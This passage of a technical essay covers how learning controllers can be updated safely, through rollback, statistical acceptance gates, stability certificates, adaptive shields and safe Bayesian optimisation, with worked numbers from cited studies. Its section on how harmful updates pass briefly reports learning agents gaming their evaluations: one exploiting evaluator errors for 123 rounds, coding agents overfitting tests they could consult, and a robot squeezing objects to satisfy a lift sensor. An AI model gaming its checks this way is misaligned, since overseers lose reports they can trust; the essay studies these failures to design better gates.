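A proof can sometimes supply the deadline for falling back. In a simulation from *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026), an adaptive controller started outside the safe set and returned in 0.53 seconds, within its proven bound of 2.32 seconds. A deadline set at that bound would not interrupt any recovery that met the proof's assumptions, but the system would wait more than four times as long as this recovery took before falling back. In the same simulation, a controller without the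 required safety margin entered the safe set after 0.71 seconds and then left again. A monitor that treated a single safe reading as recovery would have missed this failure.

### Why restoring old parameters does not restore the plant

Some designs respond to an alarm by restoring the controller's previous parameters, which is called rollback. Restoring parameters is easy in software, but it leaves the plant in the state that the rejected parameters produced.

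Suppose a controller with new gains has heated the water heater's full tank to 95 °C, with inflow at 10 °C. Even if the monitor cuts the power, the water needs about three seconds to cool to 90 °C, and the heater's safety limit allows only two. The monitor would have had to cut the power before the water passed about 93 °C, or earlier if the water had already spent time above 90 °C.

Restoring a controller's old parameters may not fully restore its old behaviour. For example, restoring the gains of a water heater's PID controller does not clear its accumulated error. If the water was below its setpoint for a long time, that error can keep the power on even after the temperature passes the setpoint. A complete rollback must therefore reset the controller's internal state as well as its parameters.

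Other effects continue after the old settings return. Insulin that a pump has already delivered, for example, keeps lowering blood sugar. Luo and colleagues similarly note that engineers can restore a robot's software, but a damaged object stays damaged. A person may also have to put the scene back in order before the robot can try again.

The old parameters may also no longer suit the plant, as with the damaged aircraft's original gain of 0. A fallback controller needs to work from the damaged plant's current state, and good performance before the fault does not guarantee that it will.

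Repeated rollback can create a new instability because the monitor keeps switching between the new gains and the old ones, as in Ng and Kim's counterexample. A minimum time between switches reduces this risk, but a fault that leaves 0.69 seconds to respond may allow only one switch.

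## Gates that rely on statistical evidence

Restoring a controller's old parameters cannot repair a damaged plant, so a gated design tests each candidate update before giving it control. The usual test is a statistical estimate of how much the candidate improves on the current controller.

### From data to a decision

Evidence about a controller that is not yet in charge can come from simulation, logged data, shadow running or limited trials.

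Simulation takes few resources and is harmless, but it measures performance on a model of the plant. Ma and Wu (2026) show in *When Validation Stops Learning* that more simulated trials do not correct a wrong model. They took a toy plant whose response weakens as the push gets larger, fitted a straight-line model to small pushes, and searched for policies that worked well in that model. The success rate was about 41 percentage points higher in the model than on the true plant, and fresh random draws from the model left the gap almost unchanged. When the true plant did follow a straight line, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

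Logged data come from the real plant and require no extra collection, but they contain little about actions that the current controller never took. In shadow running, the candidate receives live sensor readings and computes commands, but only the current controller's commands reach the plant. Engineers can see where the two controllers disagree, but not what would have happened if the plant had followed the candidate. For example, if a water heater's candidate controller computes a command of 14 kW and the current controller sends 10 kW, the next temperature reading reflects the 10 kW.

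Limited trials give the candidate real control for short periods, with a monitor and a fallback controller standing by. They show directly how the plant responds to the candidate, but they put the plant at risk.

A gate can compare a candidate controller with the current one by having a robot attempt a task from the same starting position under each. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the candidate's score minus the current controller's is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference over n pairs of attempts is the estimated improvement. Subtracting a margin for chance variation gives the lower confidence bound, and the gate admits the candidate if that bound is above zero. Ma and Wu's version also computes an upper bound and rejects the candidate if that bound falls short of the requirement. If it neither admits nor rejects the candidate, it defers and keeps the current controller.

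### How many trials the Hoeffding bound requires

Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin without any assumption about how the differences are distributed, as long as the pairs are independent and every difference lies in a known range. For differences between −1 and 1, the chance that the average overstates the true improvement by r or more is at most e^(−nr²/2). Setting this equal to an error allowance δ and solving for r gives the margin:

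r = √(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

With 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the observed gain is also 0.05, or five extra successes per hundred attempts, the margin must shrink below 0.05. This takes 2 ln(20)/0.05², or about 2,400 pairs.

A controller that keeps learning will propose many updates. If 100 useless updates are each tested at the 5% level, up to five could pass on average. To keep the chance of permitting even one of them at 5%, the designer can divide the level for each test by 100, which raises the requirement to about 6,100 pairs per update.

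| Observed gain | Pairs for a single update | Pairs for each of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 6,100 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 152,000 |

Making the test 100 times stricter requires only about two and a half times as many trials, whereas halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number. Small improvements therefore take the most trials to prove, and a controller that is already good has mostly small improvements left to make.

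The designer may not know how many updates there will be. Ma and Wu give attempt t an allowance of 6δ/(π²t²). With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%, and the total never exceeds 5% no matter how long the system runs.

### Paired tests that need fewer trials

Hoeffding's margin is wide because it has to cover the noisiest possible case, in which the two controllers get different results on every pair. After a small update, they usually get the same result. Suppose that in 160 pairs the candidate wins 12, loses 4 and ties the rest. The observed gain is again 0.05. An exact McNemar test ignores the ties and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss. A fair coin gives 12 or more heads in 16 tosses only 3.8% of the time, so the candidate passes a 5% test after 160 pairs instead of 2,400.

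Ma and Wu measured how much this matters. Their gate must confirm that the candidate improves on the new task and loses no more than five percentage points on each old one. With three comparisons to make, the Hoeffding rule needs 4,229 pairs per comparison to clear an old skill, even if the candidate never once behaves differently from the reference. An interval built from the counts of wins and losses needs 117. (A proof that the update cannot change the old behaviour would make these particular trials unnecessary.)

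They then ran the gates on a simulated pushing task with 256 candidate updates. With 2,000 test runs per update, the win-loss gate admitted 31.6% of the candidates and the Hoeffding gate admitted none. With 20,000 runs per update, the win-loss gate admitted 89% and the Hoeffding gate still admitted none. No admitted update broke its requirements.

When the gates' decisions were allowed to affect later learning, the value of the gate depended heavily on the quality of what the learner proposed. With 2,000 test runs per update, the win-loss gate finished at 59.6% success. A learner that retrained on old and new data together, and installed every update without testing it, reached 100%. Its proposals were nearly all good, so a gate could only slow it down. Another ungated learner, which trained only on the newest task, finished at 28.1%, below the 31.4% of a policy that never changed. Luo and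 colleagues note that the study's evidence is analytical and synthetic, and that a hardware safety comparison has yet to be run.

### A separate test for rare failures

Average performance can improve while rare, serious failures become more common. A new insulin-dosing rule might keep blood sugar in range for more of the night but cause a dangerous low once in 500 nights. The gate therefore needs a second test that checks the failure rate.

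If a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 5% at about 3,000 trials, so that many trials without a failure are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is lower. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. A claim that the rate is below 1 in a million requires about 3 million trials without a failure. A candidate that passes the 2,400-pair performance test with no failures could still fail as often as once in 800 trials.

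At one trial a night, 3,000 trials take more than eight years, and the patient's response to insulin would change long before they were finished. The trials can also cause the harm they are meant to detect, since a candidate that fails once in 500 trials would fail about six times in 3,000. Engineers can run the trials with a fallback controller ready, but they then have to count each time it takes over as a failure.

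*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a safety test in which designers assign costs to unwanted events, and the algorithm releases a policy only if the upper confidence bound on its expected total cost is below a threshold. The test limits the average cost, so its protection against a rare catastrophe depends on how large a cost the designers assigned to that event.

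### High-confidence policy improvement and Seldonian algorithms

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to run such a gate on logged data alone. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error allowance δ. The algorithm returns a new policy or reports "No Solution Found", and the chance that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. If the user sets the minimum at the current controller's performance, the algorithm becomes a gate on improvement.

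The lower bound, which the same researchers introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), relies on importance sampling. Importance sampling requires logs from a controller that chose its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. The algorithm weights each logged run's score by the probability of that run's actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the old controller. Runs that the candidate is more likely to produce than the old controller therefore count for more, and the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance.

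The weights become erratic in long runs. Suppose that at every step the old controller makes a large correction with probability 0.1 and the candidate with probability 0.2. Each large correction doubles the weight, and each small one multiplies it by 0.89. By a standard approximation, it takes about three logged runs of 10 steps to provide as much information as one direct trial of the candidate, or about 38,000 logged runs of 100 steps. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 100 steps in five seconds, so this method suits problems with few decisions, such as one insulin dose per meal, much better than flight control.

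Thomas and colleagues also note that the method underestimates performance if the candidate takes actions the old controller never took. Underestimating is cautious when the score measures success, but when the score measures harm, it leaves out the harm that untried actions would cause.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to turn the weighted scores into a lower bound. The first makes no false assumptions but is very cautious. When they used it to compute 95% bounds on a skewed distribution, it made no errors in 100,000 repetitions, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data), give tighter bounds. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe" because their added assumptions are reasonable but usually false.

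The algorithm uses one-fifth of the data to search for a single candidate and keeps the rest for one final test, because testing two candidates on the same data could double the error rate. The original paper put the chance of accepting a bad policy over k successive updates at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and no longer limits the risk.

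*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to other kinds of machine learning. The user writes a function g that is positive when a solution behaves undesirably, and the algorithm must keep g at or below zero with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. According to Stanford News (2019), the researchers used a blood-glucose simulator to show how an insulin pump could learn doses for one person while avoiding complications from too much or too little insulin, but they were not ready to try it on people.

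*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) adopts a new driving policy when the bootstrap lower bound on its performance exceeds the estimated performance of the current one. That comparison ignores uncertainty about the current policy. If the current policy's true score is 80 but its estimate from the test data is 76, a candidate with a lower bound of 77 passes even though it may be worse. A bound on the difference between the two policies' scores would avoid this problem. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) finds that an assumption behind a published guarantee for a related family of methods does not hold in general, and proposes corrected versions of those methods.

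### Tests that can stop at any time

Engineers who check an ordinary 5% test after every trial and stop at the first favourable result, as they naturally want to, will admit a useless candidate far more than 5% of the time.

A gate can use the same running score that some monitors use to detect faults, which starts at 1 and triggers an alarm at 20. The gate multiplies the score by 1.5 whenever the candidate succeeds and the current controller fails from the same starting position, and halves it in the opposite case. The score doesn't change when both succeed or both fail. Engineers can admit the candidate as soon as the score reaches 20, with the same 5% limit on the chance of an error.

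This flexibility requires some extra trials. The gate needs eight straight wins, which bring the score to about 26, while an ordinary test planned in advance for five untied pairs would need only five. A candidate that wins three-quarters of its untied pairs needs about two dozen such pairs to pass.

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes an automated system for improving robot policies. It uses an ordinary confidence interval so that the program in charge does not have to store a running score. The system promotes a candidate outright only if the gain is at least 1.5 times the interval's half-width, and sends smaller gains to a paired confirmation test. For example, a rise from 30 successes in 50 to 40 in 50 is a gain of 20 percentage points, but the threshold under its formula is about 26, so the candidate would go to the confirmation test.

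Experiments with language-model software, where trials are much easier to run, show what happens without such caution. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), a "greedy" gate, which accepted any edit that raised the measured score, let through 40.0% of edits that changed nothing, while a paired test let through 1.3%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that greedy acceptance installed the most harmful changes when the test sets were small. With 16 test examples, strict tests rarely accepted anything. Rejecting nearly everything was the best policy on a task where few proposals helped, but it missed improvements on a task where more of them did. A gate calibrated on pilot data clearly beat greedy acceptance at that size, but its advantage over a strict paired test was within the margin of error.

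### Gates in robot systems

Robots rarely get thousands of trials per update, so current systems use looser rules. One of the better-documented examples is Robo-COP, described in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A language-model planner controls a robot arm by calling either scripted motions or a learned policy that turns camera images and instructions into movement. The system fine-tunes the policy on examples of skills it has carried out successfully, including those from attempts that failed overall.

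Robo-COP tests each candidate policy during operation, for up to 25 attempts in simulation. The planner tries the candidate first and falls back to the old policy or a scripted motion if the candidate fails. To be adopted, the candidate must keep overall task success within 10 percentage points of its recent level and stay within 10 points on skills that earlier updates added. A language-model reviewer must also confirm that the candidate itself performed the skills it was trained for, since a fallback can complete a task after the candidate fails.

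None of this is a confidence bound, and the task-success check is weak by itself. A candidate that lowered true success from 70% to 55% would pass it about 38% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues compared three systems on ten simulated tasks, with 50 held-out tests per task. A version that never changed its policy succeeded 64.8% of the time. A version that fine-tuned on a fixed schedule and installed every result reached only 65.8%. Robo-COP, which rejected 5 of its 12 candidates, reached 73.8%.

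The eight-point advantage over scheduled fine-tuning does not come from the gate alone, because Robo-COP also chose when to train. Results also varied a lot between runs. On the four tasks where Robo-COP kept its original policy, it still beat the frozen version by an average of 5.5 points, which a better policy cannot explain. On the six tasks where it adopted an update, the average gain was 11.3 points, but on three of them it finished 6, 14 and 18 points behind the frozen version. Some of those adoptions may have been wrong permissions, but one learning run per system on each task is not enough to tell.

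Average success on three physical tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The entire increase came from one task, where successes rose from 7 in 20 to 14 in 20. With 20 pairs, the Hoeffding margin is about 0.55, which is larger than the observed gain of 0.35, so a strict gate would have refused this apparently good update. On another task, the gate rejected a candidate. On the third, the system never chose to train, and when the researchers forced an update and skipped verification, success was 20% instead of 40%. These physical tests measured task completion and did not compare how safely the systems behaved.

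Luo and colleagues describe a similar result from another simulated robot study. Accepting every revision made the system worse within a few rounds. Keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised the success rate from 51% to 67%, with 100 trials per round.

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *RegenHarness*, focus on who controls the gate. Their system revises a robot's task templates, choice of skills and recovery rules between missions, without changing its models' weights. A revision must pass a fixed set of regression checks, improve a measure named in advance and be authorised for release. The checks include cases with out-of-date evidence, duplicate requests and interrupted runs. The program that proposes revisions is not permitted to weaken these conditions, and a mission in progress keeps the version it started with. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the system on a four-legged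 robot that inspects a warehouse, but they report no measured gain from revisions, so the gate itself remains untested.

### How harmful updates pass

Engineers who pick the best of many candidates are more likely to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose 20 candidates are exactly as good as the current controller, which succeeds half the time, and engineers test each on 100 trials. The highest-scoring candidate will appear about nine percentage points better than the current controller. If the engineers test each candidate separately at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

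Reusing the same test cases causes the same problem more slowly, because the learner gradually adapts to those cases. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which coding agents improved on tests they could consult, then lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 when hidden tests changed the conditions. To avoid this problem, Ma and Wu's gate draws fresh cases for every attempt. *RoboACE* (2026) compares the candidate and the stable version on the same tasks, starting positions and budgets, and keeps its final evaluation outside the learning loop.

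Even a well-run test covers only the conditions sampled. Three thousand clean trials of a water heater in July, with inflow at 18 °C, are no evidence about inflow at 2 °C in January. The number of trials can also overstate the evidence if they aren't fully independent, as when a robot's trials all use the same worn gripper or the same way of resetting the scene.

Safeguards that matter only in rare conditions are especially easy to lose. For example, a candidate might stop using one of the heater's two thermometers. It performs exactly as before while both work, so a gate that requires only "no worse" performance will accept it, but it becomes dangerous if the remaining thermometer fails. *Masked Erosion* studies how acceptance gates lose redundant safeguards in this way. Its paired test rarely accepts an edit that makes no measurable difference, which helps protect the spare thermometer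 but would also block most harmless simplifications.

A metric can leave out the harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns to lift objects faster by squeezing them hard enough to cause damage, while a sensor that checks only for a lift records a success. They also cite a simulated study in which changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds but the robot never completed the target task, partly because the learning agent was exploiting errors in the evaluator.

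Wang and colleagues encountered a milder case in one of their navigation tests, in which the robot had to drive around a circuit and return to its starting point. The robot counted as having arrived if it was within 0.40 metres of the goal, but it started only about 0.23 metres away. A check on distance alone would have passed a robot that never moved, so their system also required evidence that the robot had left and come back.

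More trials do not help if the gate and the learner share a faulty sensor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that shared sensor or model errors need independent adjudication. In Robo-COP, the same language model plans the robot's actions and reviews its candidate policies, so its misjudgments could affect both.

Suppose scale builds up on the water heater's thermometer, so it responds slowly and smooths out brief peaks. Larger gains push the water to 93 °C for three seconds, which breaks the safety limit, but the thermometer never shows more than 88 °C. The learner records a faster response with no overshoot, and the gate confirms this because it reads the same thermometer. After 3,000 such trials, the gate would certify a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, even though the controller fails every time. A second thermometer, kept out of the learner's data, would have shown the overshoot on the first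 trial.

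## Gates that rely on a mathematical certificate

A certificate is a mathematical condition that guarantees stability or safety if certain assumptions about the plant are true. A gate can check whether a candidate update meets this condition, sometimes with a single calculation, and so avoid most of the trials that a statistical gate needs. The assumptions are usually limits, such as the size of the largest disturbance, and someone has to supply them before the controller starts to learn.

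### Why checking the new controller alone is not enough

The obvious certificate, a proof that the candidate controller stabilises the plant, is not enough, because switching between two stabilising controllers can itself cause instability. Ng and Kim showed this with a pair of matrices. A swinging robot joint illustrates the physical cause.

Let x be the angle between the joint and its target, and let the controller set the joint's acceleration:

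x'' = −kx − 0.1x'.

The gain k acts like the stiffness of a spring, and the last term adds light damping. With k = 1 or k = 4, any swing dies out, its amplitude halving about every 14 seconds, so both controllers pass the check.

If the joint starts at rest, 1 degree from its target, with the gain k at 4, it reaches the target after 0.8 seconds, moving at 1.92 degrees per second. If the learner then lowers the gain to 1, the weaker pull toward the target takes longer to stop the joint, which swings out to 1.78 degrees on the other side. If the learner raises the gain back to 4 at that peak and repeats the cycle, the swing grows by 78% every 2.3 seconds, or more than 300-fold in 23 seconds. A learner would produce this pattern if it raised the gain whenever the error peaked and lowered it whenever the error reached zero.

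The spring stores energy of kx²/2, where k is the gain and x is the distance from the target. If the gain stays fixed at either 1 or 4, damping steadily removes energy from the swing. But raising the gain from 1 to 4 at the end of a swing quadruples the stored energy, and lowering it again at the target, where x is zero, removes none.

A designer could require the learner to wait after each increase until damping has removed the added energy, which takes about 14 seconds here. Alternatively, the designer could allow changes only when x is small, since a change at 0.1 degrees adds a hundredth of the energy that the same change adds at 1 degree.

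### A gain budget for each update

Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, build a gate on the second option. Their plant is already stable, with a simple fixed controller stabilizing it if necessary, and a neural network adds commands to improve performance. In their rule, the "gain" of a plant or network is the most it can amplify a whole signal over time.

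Let γ_F be an upper bound on the plant's gain and γ_M the gain of the new network. When the network takes over at state x, it starts with no memory and receives x as its first input. Its later inputs are the disturbances w, which it estimates by subtracting a model's prediction from the measured state. Writing ‖·‖ for the size of a whole signal, its commands u satisfy

‖u‖ ≤ γ_M(|x| + ‖w‖),

and the plant's states from then on have a size of at most γ_F(|x| + ‖u‖ + ‖w‖). Substituting the first bound into the second gives

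γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| + γ_F(γ_M + 1)‖w‖.

The second term is the effect of disturbances, which would be present without any switching. The first is the cost of switching at x, and the gate requires it to stay within a budget r. Solving for the new network's gain gives the rule:

γ_M ≤ r/(γ_F|x|) − 1.

With γ_F = 2 and r = 1, the gate allows the following gains.

| Size of the state, \|x\| | Largest gain allowed |
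|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or more | No update admitted |

The gate therefore closes when the plant is most disturbed. Keeping the old network preserves stability, but that network's poor performance may be why x is large. A cautious estimate of the plant also closes the gate sooner. If engineers can prove only that γ_F is at most 4, the gate rejects any network with a gain of 0.25 or more.

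The budgets must also be limited over many updates, and the limit depends on how size is defined. If size means total energy over an unlimited run, the budgets must shrink fast enough for their combined effect to remain finite. Halving the budget at each update would satisfy this, but the tenth update would have a budget of about 0.002 and need a state below 0.001. If size means the peak value, the budgets only need a fixed upper limit, so adaptation can continue indefinitely.

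As with Ng and Kim's filter, the proof guarantees that the state stays bounded, but not that it stays in the safe set. Using peak values, with r = 1, networks of gain up to 4 and disturbances up to 0.05, the bound on the state is 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.05, or 1.5, which is three times the size at which the gate stops admitting updates. A plant with a safety limit of 1 would therefore need further protection.

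Stability does not depend on finding the best network, so the program can stop its search early and install whatever network it has, as long as the gain is within the limit. It can attempt updates on a fixed schedule, or set the gain limit in advance and wait until the state is small enough. For a gain of 4, the state would have to be 0.1 or less.

Saccani and colleagues tested the scheduled version, which attempted an update every 0.1 seconds, on two simulated robots passing through a narrow valley. Over 50 runs, it reduced the average cost by 35.1% compared with a network trained beforehand and never updated. With sudden pushes added, the reduction was 40.3%. In a second simulation, with moving obstacles, the method also had a lower cost than a planner that recalculated its commands at every step.

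These results show that gated updates can improve on a fixed network, but they don't show how much the gate contributed, because neither experiment compared gated updates with the same updates installed without a gate. The stability proof also doesn't cover collision avoidance, which came from penalties in the cost function.

Updates that each pass a check on their own can fail it when combined. *Local Certificate Repair for Asynchronous Controller Updates in Recommender Systems* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) studies a network whose operators each update their own part of a shared controller. If two updates would each use 60% of the remaining stability margin, each passes when checked alone, but together they need 120%. The proposed gate therefore reserves part of the margin for each update it approves, including those not yet installed.

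Mariano and Frasca also limit how often operators can change the shared certificate. If each change could double an energy-like quantity that otherwise falls at a rate of 0.1 per second, changes would have to be more than about 7 seconds apart on average. Their example is a simulated recommendation network with 240 users, but an aircraft with separate learning controllers for pitch and roll could face the same problem.

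### Safe exploration by confidence bounds

A gate can also use a certificate to approve settings that nobody has tried. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which does this by assuming that similar settings give similar results.

Suppose the safety score of a water heater's gain is its headroom, the number of degrees between the peak temperature and 90 °C. A run with a gain of 2.0 leaves at least 6 degrees of headroom after allowing for measurement noise. If the designer knows that headroom changes by at most 10 degrees per unit of gain, every gain up to 2.6 is safe. A run at 2.6 that leaves at least 4 degrees then extends the approved range to 3.0. Two runs are enough to approve this range because the assumed limit on how fast headroom changes replaces most of the evidence that would otherwise have to come from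 testing.

SafeOpt begins with at least one setting known to be safe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates each setting's score, with an uncertainty band that widens away from the data. It approves a setting if the lower edge of the band and the smoothness limit together imply that the score is above the threshold. It then considers the approved settings that might be the best or might extend the approved range, and tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

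If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt avoids unsafe settings with a chosen probability and converges to the best setting it can reach safely. It may never find a better setting beyond an unsafe region. Sui and colleagues evaluated it on synthetic data, movie recommendations and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied it to tuning flight controllers.

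### Shields that loosen as the plant becomes known

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, apply the certificate to individual actions. A shield checks each action the learner proposes and substitutes a fallback action if it can't prove the proposal safe. Their shield replaces its worst-case assumptions with tighter ones as measurements arrive, whereas an ordinary shield keeps them fixed.

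One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. When the controller requests an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. If the brakes can request a deceleration of B, the shield can rely on a braking rate of only

b = θ_low·B − φ_high,

where θ_low is the lowest value that θ might have and φ_high the highest value of φ. A train moving at speed v then needs a distance of v²/2b to stop.

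Suppose B is 1 m/s² and the train is moving at 20 m/s. If the shield starts with θ_low = 0.5 and φ_high = 0.1, it can rely on 0.4 m/s² and must begin braking 500 metres before the stopping point. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9 and lower φ_high to 0.05, the braking rate becomes 0.85 m/s² and the distance falls to about 235 metres. (Both distances ignore the delay between control decisions.)

An expert proves the shield safe in advance, leaving θ_low and φ_high as symbols so that the proof covers every valid pair of values. While the train runs, the program only substitutes new numbers for these symbols. The proof must also show that better knowledge never turns a state previously considered safe into an unsafe one.

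The measurements are noisy, so each bound estimated from them uses up part of a total error allowance, as each attempt does in Ma and Wu's gate. Suppose acceleration measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and the shield allows a 1 in 100 million chance that a new bound is wrong. A single measurement then needs a margin of about 1.12 m/s², which is too large to be useful for this train. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.11 m/s². Once the allowance runs out, the shield stops estimating bounds from noisy measurements but continues to protect the train.

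The learner can choose how to use the allowance and which measurements to combine, but it must choose without access to their values. Otherwise it could keep the favourable measurements and discard the rest. Feng and colleagues also forbid reusing a measurement in later control cycles, because earlier measurements may already have influenced the plant's later states.

The table compares agents with no shield, a fixed shield and an adaptive shield on simulated tasks. It gives average scores after training, where higher is better.

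| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a repeated hill route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on smoother tracks, high sensor noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

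Neither kind of shield allowed a crash during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered much of the performance lost with the fixed one, and on the river task it made success possible. The robot did not have the bridge's location, so the fixed shield never let it cross. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on a lamp and follow the bank until it detected the bridge.

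The simulations satisfied the assumptions built into the shields, so the absence of crashes confirms that the method works under those assumptions, but not that a real railway would satisfy them.

### Repairing a barrier certificate after deployment

A barrier certificate is a function B of the plant's state that separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. It must be zero or negative wherever the plant can start and positive in every unsafe state. From every safe state, it must also satisfy

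B(next state) ≤ λB(current state),

for some λ between 0 and 1. If B starts at or below zero, this condition keeps it there, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a heater's controller moves the water temperature T one-tenth of the way towards 60 °C at each step. The water starts no hotter than 80 °C, and temperatures above 90 °C are unsafe. The function B = T − 85 is a valid certificate with λ = 0.9, because its next value is 0.9B − 2.5. If the learner proposes a target of 88 °C, the next value becomes 0.9B + 0.3 and the certificate fails. The new controller is still safe, as B = T − 89 proves, but a gate that checked only the old certificate would reject it.

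*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for replacement certificates. The controller already has a valid certificate, represented by a neural network, when it encounters a new permanent obstacle. The program draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the original controller and certificate everywhere outside the box.

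Inside the box, the method first keeps the controller fixed and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate network. If that fails, it adjusts the controller as well, and as a last resort it retrains both within the box. It then checks the crossings into and out of the box, because the plant can become unsafe while crossing even if the certificate on each side is valid, much as two stable controllers can be unstable when combined.

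Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated benchmarks, adding five obstacles to each. The method restored a valid certificate every time. The table shows computing times for the first three obstacles.

| Benchmark | First obstacle | Second | Third | Full retraining for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s | 1,114 s |
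| Pendulum | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s | Failed within 2 hours |

Repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as full retraining, but that average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, and the speedup in those cases ranged from about 3.5 to 26 times. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's.

Repair also compared well with a shield when the obstacles stayed in place. Over 200 runs on B1 with three obstacles, repair took 96 seconds of computing in total and every run succeeded. The shield took 573 seconds, intervened 1,354 times and succeeded in 97% of runs. Lv and colleagues consider shields better suited to obstacles that soon disappear, because a one-time repair would have little time to make up for the computing it requires.

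### Computing time

Checking the gain-budget rule takes only one division and one comparison, although finding the new network takes longer. Adaptive shields are also fast because experts complete the proofs beforehand. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, shielding added at most 15% to training time. Experts do most of the work, though 27 of the 32 required proofs were automatic or needed only trivial guidance. An experienced user could finish each of the others in under an hour.

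SafeOpt becomes slow with many settings to tune, because it searches a list of possible combinations. With 100 values for each setting, three settings give a million combinations and six give a trillion. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a variant that doesn't need such a list and works for a moderately large number of settings.

Certificate repair has a similar problem because it checks conditions on a grid of states. Its speed and success also depend on the size of the box. For the pendulum's third obstacle, repair took 14.5 seconds with the standard box and 160 seconds with a 20% larger margin. With a 40% larger margin, the program had to retrain locally, which alone took 863 seconds. With a 40% smaller margin, the repair failed. Even an 11-second repair is too slow for a robot already moving towards the obstacle, so the robot needs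 a safe way to stop and wait.

### When an assumption is false

The consequences depend on which assumption is wrong. In the gain-budget example, disturbances three times as large as expected would raise the bound on the state from 1.5 to 2.5. The state could then exceed a safety limit, but the plant would remain stable because the proof covers disturbances of any finite size.

An error in the plant model can be more serious. Consider the plant

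x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + bu(t) + w(t).

The system's gain is at most 2 if |b| ≤ 1. Suppose b is 1 but the model uses 0.7. The network estimates the disturbance by subtracting the model's prediction from the measured state, which gives w(t) + 0.3u(t), so the estimate includes part of the network's own last command. If the network multiplies that estimate by 4, each command contains 1.2 times the previous one, and the commands grow about 38-fold in 20 steps. The gate would have admitted this network at |x| = 0.1, and its gain bound of γ_F = 2 is still correct. Saccani and colleagues leave protection against model errors to future work.

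SafeOpt's safety guarantee also fails if its smoothness bound is false. If the heater's headroom can change by 20 degrees per unit of gain rather than the assumed 10, the supposedly safe gain of 2.6 could produce a peak of 96 °C. Sudden changes are worse because no finite smoothness bound can describe them. For example, a gripper may hold an object securely until its grip force falls just below the point where the object slips.

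The usual form of SafeOpt needs another bound that is harder to judge, an upper limit on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, which measures how sharply the unknown function varies. Here B stands for that limit, and the half-width of the uncertainty band is (B + c)σ, where σ is the model's uncertainty at the setting being tested and c allows for measurement noise. With B = 2, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, the half-width is 1.5, so a setting with an estimated score 1.8 above the threshold passes. If the true norm is 4, the half-width should be 2.5, and the setting's true score could be as much as 0.7 below the threshold.

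Few engineers could estimate an RKHS norm, though they may have some idea how many degrees a change in gain can add. Fiedler and colleagues found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of had replaced the valid uncertainty band with a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that an invalid norm bound caused significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on an RKHS norm bound.

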